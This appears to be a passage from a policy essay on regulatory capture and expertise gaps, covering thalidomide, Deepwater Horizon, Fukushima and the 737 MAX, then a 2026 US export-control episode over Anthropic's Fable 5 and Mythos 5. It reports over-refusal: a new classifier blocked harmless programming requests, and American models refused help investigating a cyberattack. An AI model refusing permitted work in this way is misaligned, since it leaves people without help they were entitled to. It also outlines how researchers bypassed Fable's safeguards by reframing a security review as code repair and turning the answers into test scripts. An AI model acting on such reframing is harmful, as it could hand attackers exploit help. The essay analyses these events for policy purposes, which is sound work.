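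The examiners also had the legal power to issue stronger demands or restrict the bank's activities. Staff told the reviewers that in earlier years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The review blamed this change of policy, the bank's managers, and the supervisors' failure to appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become. The Fed's head of supervision, who led the review, had taken office only in July 2022 and so had little reason to defend his predecessors' policy, but the record of known and unresolved problems does not depend on his opinion of that policy.

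More experts might have recognised the danger of a sudden run sooner, but they would have helped less if their superiors had expected them to keep collecting evidence. The bank's finances looked sound for most of that time, which made the danger harder to prove but meant the bank still had time to correct its mistakes.

### Thalidomide and a reviewer who was not convinced

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, could restart the 60-day review clock by explaining what was missing from the company's application. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, but this power was useful only to someone who could read the evidence critically.

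Kelsey had joined the FDA in August 1960, a month before the application arrived. She was new to government but had experience with drugs. Working with a chemist and another pharmacologist, she noticed that many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to experiments. The drug also made people sleepy but did not have that effect on laboratory animals, so animals might be absorbing or processing it differently. If so, the animal tests were weak evidence of its safety in humans.

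In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and painful hands and feet after taking thalidomide for months. She asked the company what it knew about this. By May she also wanted evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, a malaria drug, as adult rabbits could. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to press for approval, but her superiors supported her.

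Kelsey's questions about nerve damage and pregnancy were still keeping the drug off the U.S. market in late 1961, when doctors abroad reported limb defects that she had not predicted. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. About 10,000 babies were born with defects worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases occurred in the United States.

Canada is a better comparison than West Germany and Britain, where the law could explain the different outcome because companies did not need government approval before selling a drug. Canada had a similar system of review before sale to the United States, and the same American company applied there. Canadian officials cleared thalidomide in November 1960, it went on sale the following April, and more than 100 affected babies were born in the country. One pair of decisions can't separate expertise from luck or temperament, but it suggests that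 the power to refuse a drug was not enough without a reviewer who knew what to question.

If thalidomide had been harmless, Kelsey's requests might look like the needless delay that critics of approval regimes describe. A reviewer who blocks every product would also have stopped thalidomide, so she deserves credit mainly for her reasons. They were specific enough that the company could have answered them with better data.

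Kelsey's authority was also limited to sales, because the 1938 law did not require the FDA's permission for human trials. While she waited for answers, the company supplied thalidomide as an experimental drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. Many of the doctors kept poor records, so in 1962 the FDA struggled to find everyone who had taken it. Some of the American babies with defects were born to women who had received these samples.

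## Regulators that relied on the industry's specialists: Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Frances Kelsey depended on the manufacturer for evidence about thalidomide, but she could judge that evidence herself. A regulator who knows less also needs the company to explain what the evidence means. The American offshore oil regulator, the Japanese nuclear regulator and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) all came to rely on the industry in this way before major disasters, and official inquiries later examined how much that reliance mattered.

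### Forms of capture

Moritz von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes three forms of regulatory capture and applies them to AI. Materialist capture works through money and jobs, such as campaign donations or the hope of a post in the industry. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and friendship, which lead officials to see a company's staff as colleagues and defer to them. In information capture, a company overwhelms the regulator with technical material or shares only the evidence that suits it.

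Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak when regulation still helps but does much less good than it could.

A regulator can also fail without being captured. Its staff may know too little, the law may give it another task that conflicts with safety, politicians may block its rules, or a company may lie to it. Hiring specialists directly addresses only the lack of knowledge, although specialists are also more likely to notice a lie.

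### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), an investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board. The well leaked for 87 days.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. According to the department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, and five inspectors for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. It had no certification exam for inspectors, and almost half of those who answered a survey thought they had received too little training. Some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology at the facilities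 they were inspecting.

President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission found that the regulator's funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. It concluded that regulators were "consistently outmatched", and it wanted the government to pay enough to attract first-rate technical staff, according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011).

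The commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), shows how this affected one decision. When BP was preparing to seal the well temporarily, it asked to place a cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, although MMS rules normally called for one within 1,000 feet. The deeper plug meant that BP would have to remove more of the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas before setting the plug. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, after BP convinced him that it needed the extra depth to install another piece of equipment.

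The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The readings indicated a leak, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig explained them away. No regulation required this test or described how to do it, as the commission noted in a passage reproduced in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The cement at the bottom of the well failed, and MMS also had no detailed rules for testing it.

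MMS relied for many technical standards on the American Petroleum Institute (API), whose members knew how to drill in deep water. But Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the commission considered API a less reliable source of standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. API had long opposed rules, like those in some other countries, that would require every company to run a safety management system. MMS had considered such a rule since the early 1990s but had none in force in 2010.

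The agency's staff did not cause all of these weaknesses. In 2003 the White House opposed MMS's attempt to collect more data on warning signs of accidents. The commission blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger oversight. MMS also collected the government's income from offshore leases and production. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as writing that this gave the agency "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

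Some officials had more personal reasons to be lenient. The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. In 2008 one of them inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company, and reported no violations. This was materialist capture, but a different office oversaw the Macondo well.

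Better-trained officials could have questioned BP's plan for the plug and written rules for the test and the cement, but they would not have been on the rig that evening, when experienced drillers misread the test. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean.

The commission also reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that regulation mattered, though differences in working conditions or in how countries count deaths may explain part of the gap. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy ministry after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It also required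 each operator to submit a "safety case", a written argument that its risks were under control. The companies still supplied most of the knowledge, but they had to convince a regulator with no duty to promote drilling.

After the spill, the Interior Department made safety management systems compulsory and moved revenue collection to a separate office. By October 2011 it had also split leasing from safety enforcement. William Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, told KUNC that separating revenue collection was good but not enough. The commission also wanted companies to pay for their own regulation through fees, according to Process Instrumentation's *Oil spill commission calls for urgent overhaul of offshore drilling practices*. Congress allowed higher pay for the department's petroleum engineers, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies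 for Congress, found that the department still had trouble hiring and keeping them. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board was still calling for more robust and proactive oversight.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency power supply. Three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines and checked NISA's work.

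The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of the government's own inquiry, reports that NISA had 625 employees in April 2001, most of whom worked on industrial safety outside the nuclear field. The agency's nuclear safety staff grew from about 140 at its founding to about 260, including about 100 inspectors and emergency specialists stationed near nuclear plants. Many of the experts it hired in mid-career had been engineers at companies that supplied the nuclear industry.

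Most other officials came from the ministry's general staff, who changed posts every two or three years, so few had time to develop technical skill. The government moved officials to give them varied experience and avoid the problems that arise when someone stays in one post too long. Frequent moves can prevent officials from growing too close to a company, but they also leave the company's engineers as the only people who remember the reasons for earlier decisions.

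NISA's staff also spent much of their time on emergencies. They dealt with falsified inspection records at TEPCO in 2002, a burst pipe at another company's plant in 2004 and an earthquake that started a fire at a TEPCO plant in 2007. The same senior officials also had to respond when a gas water heater caused an accident. A group began studying how to use risk analysis in regulation in 2005 but stopped for almost four years because of another inquiry into false records. NISA put off examining tsunami risk until the final stage of its earthquake review, which it had not reached by March 2011.

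Regulators sometimes asked the industry for arguments as well as data. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission was considering whether its guidelines should cover a long loss of power. Its officials asked power companies to draft reasons why this was unnecessary, according to documents made public in 2012. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) reports that the guidelines left out long blackouts and that TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for them.

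The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima disaster, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed more than 1,000 people and concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and a case of regulatory capture. Power companies had lobbied against new requirements because they feared disruption and a weaker position in lawsuits. After the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, TEPCO, the plant's operator, was due to submit a final safety report by June 2009, but it decided internally to postpone the report until January 2016. NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew that the plant needed reinforcement but left the decision to TEPCO.

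The parliamentary inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it. More nuclear engineers might have made the warning more persuasive, but the agency already knew enough to demand protection.

TEPCO did keep one important estimate to itself. In 2008 its staff estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the height it had designed the plant for. Its managers doubted the figure and asked an engineering society to study the method. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

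NISA could have learned more from regulators abroad. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, the American nuclear regulator told plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool even if fire or explosions destroyed much of their equipment. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese companies. The parliamentary inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident. NISA's officials often missed international meetings for lack of time. According to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, they agreed to invite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back for a follow-up review only once they felt able to answer its earlier criticisms.

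The industry's own reviewers offered little protection. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which nuclear companies set up after the Chernobyl disaster, reviewed TEPCO's management in 2008 and found weaknesses in its safety culture. In October 2010 a follow-up team gave the company the top mark for progress on safety culture, partly because it had defined seven principles and taught them to employees. The reviewers had examined how TEPCO managed safety, which the company could improve without building a higher seawall. When the tsunami struck in March 2011, the plant had no adequate defence against it.

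Ministry officials also went on to work for power companies. In 2011 the ministry disclosed that 68 had done so over the previous 50 years. A former head of its energy agency became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after retiring. Such jobs may have encouraged leniency, but the ministry's open support for nuclear power would have encouraged it even without them.

### How Japan's reforms have fared

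In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the Environment Ministry. The law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. New rules also let it apply current safety standards to old plants. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation with about 400 employees, which gave it more of the expertise it needed in-house.

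Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes cosmetic. Kurokawa was judging how well the government had followed his own inquiry's recommendations, but an outside team from the IAEA also found problems in 2016. It said that the inspection rules were too rigid and that inspectors should be able to go anywhere in a plant at any time. The Japan Times' *Foreign advisers fear for loss of nuclear regulators independence* (2015) reported fears that a scheduled review might move the authority to the Cabinet Office, under closer political control, but the authority was not moved.

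The industry was more positive. In 2015 the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) praised the regulator for issuing new standards quickly with few people while "strictly maintaining its independence". Praise from the industry is weak evidence of independence, but the regulator's later decisions also point to it. A new inspection system gave inspectors freer access from 2020. In November 2024 the regulator refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. Given these decisions, "cosmetic" now seems too harsh.

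The independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) contrasts two ways of regulating. In "homework style" regulation, officials set tasks and treat a plant as safe once the company has completed them. In objective-driven regulation, they set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company decide how to meet it. This makes better use of the company's knowledge but requires more of officials, who have to judge unfamiliar solutions instead of checking off a list.

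### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On each flight, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to correct.

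American law lets the FAA delegate certification to qualified private people. The agency had long appointed individual engineers at aircraft makers to do some of this work. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company select and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. These employees, still paid by Boeing, checked whether designs met the rules and approved many of them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the authorization, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

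The FAA could decide which parts of a project to keep for its own engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had described MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system that would rarely activate, so it attracted little attention.

Boeing then extended MCAS, which it had designed for unusual high-speed turns, to lower speeds, where the software could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.

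The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's certification work on MCAS because it had "inadequate awareness" of the system and limited involvement. Too few FAA specialists took part, and some of the agency's engineers had little experience of key technical features. The agency also had very few experts on how people interact with machines, although Boeing's safety case depended on how quickly pilots would react.

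Boeing submitted the relevant information in fragments, and its documents never described MCAS as a complete system. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) described this as a failure to brief regulators adequately. During certification, a mention of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand the system. In a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

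*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds.

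The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had good reason to be cautious about speaking up, because their careers depended on the company they were judging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Embedded assessors at AI companies have equally good access to information but are in a better position to speak up, because they work for another organisation.

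More specialists at the FAA would not have solved every problem. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts in disputes with Boeing, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

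### Delegation after the crashes

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed properly involved. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to a large pool of expertise. American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, during which the FAA delegated heavily. The reviewers wanted more experienced engineers in the office that supervised Boeing, and they wanted Boeing's representatives to be able to talk to the FAA without fear of punishment.

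In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for companies that interfere with them. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate their certification. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit where these employees work, which made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

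In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it. This was a manufacturing error rather than a flaw in the certified design, but investigators criticised the FAA for not dealing effectively with Boeing's repeated lapses in record-keeping.

The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual new aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under the new arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which let the agency regularly compare Boeing's work with its own.

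### How much was ignorance?

The three regulators all lacked specialists, but other causes contributed to each disaster.

| | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Inspectors relied on companies to explain equipment | Frequent transfers prevented officials from building expertise | Key engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become |
| Conflicting task | MMS also raised revenue from drilling | NISA's ministry promoted nuclear power | None in law since 1996, when Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation |
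| Political or management pressure | The White House and Congress resisted stronger oversight | The industry lobbied ministers and regulators | Congress encouraged delegation, and FAA managers overruled specialists |
| Concealment | Not a main cause of the weak rules | TEPCO held back its tsunami estimate | Boeing's pilots deceived the FAA |

Regulators' lack of knowledge mattered most for the 737 MAX. An FAA engineer who understood the final version of MCAS could have asked why it relied on a single sensor, and Boeing could have corrected the design before the plane carried passengers. Lack of knowledge mattered least at Fukushima, where NISA had known about the main danger for years. Deepwater Horizon is in between, because MMS lacked both the skill to write better rules and the political support to impose them.

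Conflicting tasks also made regulators more likely to remain ignorant. Politicians who valued income from drilling had little reason to pay for more inspectors. A regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power was unlikely to look for reasons to close plants. Nolan McCarty's model predicts that complexity will favour the regulated firm even without such a conflict, so separating promotion from safety regulation should help but will not remove regulators' dependence on the industry's specialists.

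Ignorance and concealment are also hard to separate, because a company can hide more from a regulator that knows less. Boeing could leave MCAS out of a manual because few people at the FAA would notice it was missing. A better-informed regulator cannot force a company to be honest, but it can ask narrower questions, whose answers are easier to prove false.

### Officials who later work for the industry

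If regulators hire people who understand the industry, those people may later want to return to it. Critics expect them to favour companies that might hire them. But companies may prefer to hire officials who have regulated well, in which case the prospect of moving would encourage officials to do so. Studies have found evidence for both effects.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. They measured how aggressive the enforcement was by the damages the SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether it named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been more aggressive, which suggests that they were demonstrating their skill. The study also found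 some evidence of the opposite effect among lawyers based in Washington.

Many American patent examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. The examiners were also more lenient towards firms that they might have wanted to join. Later inventors cited the additional patents less often, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

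The studies probably disagree in large part because the two jobs differ. An SEC lawyer works in public against a skilled opponent, and a law firm that defends companies wants to hire someone who can win. A patent examiner makes thousands of decisions that few people notice, and the firm that files an application benefits directly when the examiner grants it. Neither study could randomly assign officials to future jobs, so lawyers who were ambitious from the start might have both prosecuted harder and moved to better-paid posts.

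The political scientist Jeffrey Cohen (1986) studied members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. He found that those who later worked for the industry became more supportive of it mainly in their final year in office. Comparing an official's last year with earlier ones can therefore reveal a change that a career-long average would hide.

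An AI regulator's staff would share features of both groups. A tester who publishes a serious flaw in a well-known model demonstrates skill to every developer, much as an SEC lawyer does in court. But the few companies that submit models would also be the tester's most likely future employers, and a decision not to pursue an ambiguous test result could easily go unnoticed. Such favours would be easier to detect if the regulator published its reasons for clearing a model as well as for objecting to one.

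Governments can also make officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. Von Knebel warns that such cooling-off periods can deter good applicants by limiting their careers. They would be especially damaging in AI, where two years away from current models could leave a specialist with outdated skills. A shorter ban that covered only the developers whose models the official had reviewed would restrict officials less. But there are about five leading developers, and an experienced tester might soon have reviewed models from all of them.

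## Knowledge or authority: the American interventions of 2026

The inquiries into Fukushima and the 737 MAX could compare what regulators knew with what they did. No comparable inquiry has reported on the American government's handling of frontier models in 2026, and much of the public evidence comes from anonymous officials or from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. That evidence still allows a rough test of whether the officials who made the decisions knew too little about the models, or whether people with enough knowledge lacked influence over the decisions.

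### Eighteen days in June

The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June. Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials that his researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
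| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, and Anthropic shuts both off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model. Anthropic added strong safeguards to Fable for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

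Accounts differ on how Amazon's findings reached the White House. Amazon's researchers first told Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion, about the problem. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of every leading developer's models. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the company was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems with Fable.

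The next morning Bessent met national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and other senior officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that day and argued that the bypass was too narrow to be dangerous. The government wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

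The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch and questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives its weights or code. The Commerce Department has many export lawyers, so the poor fit probably reflects haste and the lack of a more suitable law.

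Commerce eased the controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but, as Mayer Brown notes, the restriction on Fable remained unchanged for another four days.

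### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when the researchers asked. They then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

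Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and she thinks blocking such requests would weaken defenders without stopping attackers. But Kahn (2026) observes in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

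Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost little when Fable was withdrawn, because they could get much the same help from other models.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it chose both the tests and the outside reviewer. Moussouris also already had a settled view of export controls, having spent years negotiating exemptions to an earlier set for defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris wrote that they had not yet read the report.

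The comparison shows that weaker models could do what Fable did in the report, but it doesn't show what Fable would do if someone used the same technique on code too hard for those models. Mythos is much better than weaker models at finding unknown flaws and combining them into an attack. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of these special abilities, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder code. A government specialist could have run one by giving Fable and several weaker models the same difficult programs.

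Whether that test matters depends on what officials are trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, based on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, from a capability-based approach, under which a dangerous ability is enough to justify control. Suppose attackers using weaker models can find 20 of the 100 serious flaws in a program. A jailbroken Fable that found 22 would add 2, while one that found 60 would add 40. Officials using the capability-based approach might block Fable in both cases.

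Hoefer thinks that agencies will come to favour the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer. Officials who use it don't need to know what every other model can do. A competence gap could therefore make the government stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. But Hoefer also sees a serious argument for this approach, since the capability may already have spread by the time a government has proof.

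By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Blocking harmless requests can also harm security. In a US Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats recalled that after the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, American models refused so many requests for help with the investigation that the company had to rely on a Chinese model.

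Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes to score each one on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. It might score higher on the last, because rewording a request takes no specialist knowledge.

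### What the government's own specialists knew

The government had examined Fable before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

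CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic withdrew it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly also received a briefing on what the model could do. If these accounts are right, one part of the government had cleared a model that another part removed three days after its release.

CAISI's conclusions are harder to establish. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, so the public knows its opinion mainly through Anthropic. The company wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even strong safeguards can have a weak spot, so this assessment doesn't contradict Amazon's finding, but it makes a worldwide shutdown harder to justify. However, Anthropic's safety documentation for the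 models lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This may be because CAISI found less or because Anthropic left out CAISI's findings.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. But Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the outcome. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because the law does not require such a review for this kind of letter.

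Officials did consult the National Security Agency, which employs some of the government's best hackers, so some expertise was involved. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had run Amazon's findings past the agency and felt they had "proof". But confirming that a technique works is much quicker than finding out whether it gives attackers anything new, and nobody has published what officials asked the agency. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce who had carried out the technical evaluation and whether other models had the same capability (US House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In August the five senators were still asking which agencies judged the risk.

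Commerce also had an advisory committee suited to the problem. It advises the department on export controls for computers and software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)*. Its work includes judging whether comparable products are available abroad, which was the central question about Fable. Moussouris is a member, but she received the Amazon report from Anthropic and wrote that nobody had expected the order.

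There is no public sign that Commerce consulted the committee, though its members must keep their deliberations confidential. It may not have been active. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* still included it on 31 May, but by 10 June listed only two others. Its charter ran from 2025 to 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put its cost at about $53,000 a year, so closing it would have saved almost nothing. Such committees meet about four times a year and could hardly have produced a formal opinion in an afternoon, but an official could have telephoned a member.

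The officials on the calls with Amodei were responsible for finance, trade, cyber policy and running the White House. Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials until the following Monday, after both models had gone offline. The White House was also losing some of its technology advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. The government knew a good deal about Fable, but the specialists who had tested it had no formal part in the decision.

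### Why the government acted

Officials presented the order as a last resort. According to Sacks, in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the government told Amodei about the jailbreak, he refused to fix it, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. An official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic agrees that it disputed the danger, which is good evidence that the dispute happened but not that the danger was real. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before that Friday.

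A more sympathetic explanation is that officials were being cautious under uncertainty. An official who hears on Thursday that the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have been broken may reasonably want to withdraw it until experts have checked. This fits the speed of the decision, though no official document gives this reasoning. It explains the first few days better than what followed, because Anthropic had already compared Fable with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, and government testers could have repeated the comparison over the weekend.

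The government may also have feared for its own computers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks. This explanation rests on one anonymous official, but the dates fit. The executive order published in the Federal Register gave agencies until 2 July to start strengthening the defences of government systems, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. However, Anthropic's new classifier was also ready by 30 June, which could equally explain the timing. If unprepared systems were the main reason, officials knew something that Anthropic and its outside reviewer did not, and evidence about weaker models would not have fully addressed their concern.

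Reports of Chinese access are harder to judge. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on one source for the claim that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this during talks about the jailbreak and the controls. There is better evidence that officials were worried about who had access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos before Anthropic told it about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly urging emergency export controls before Fable's release.

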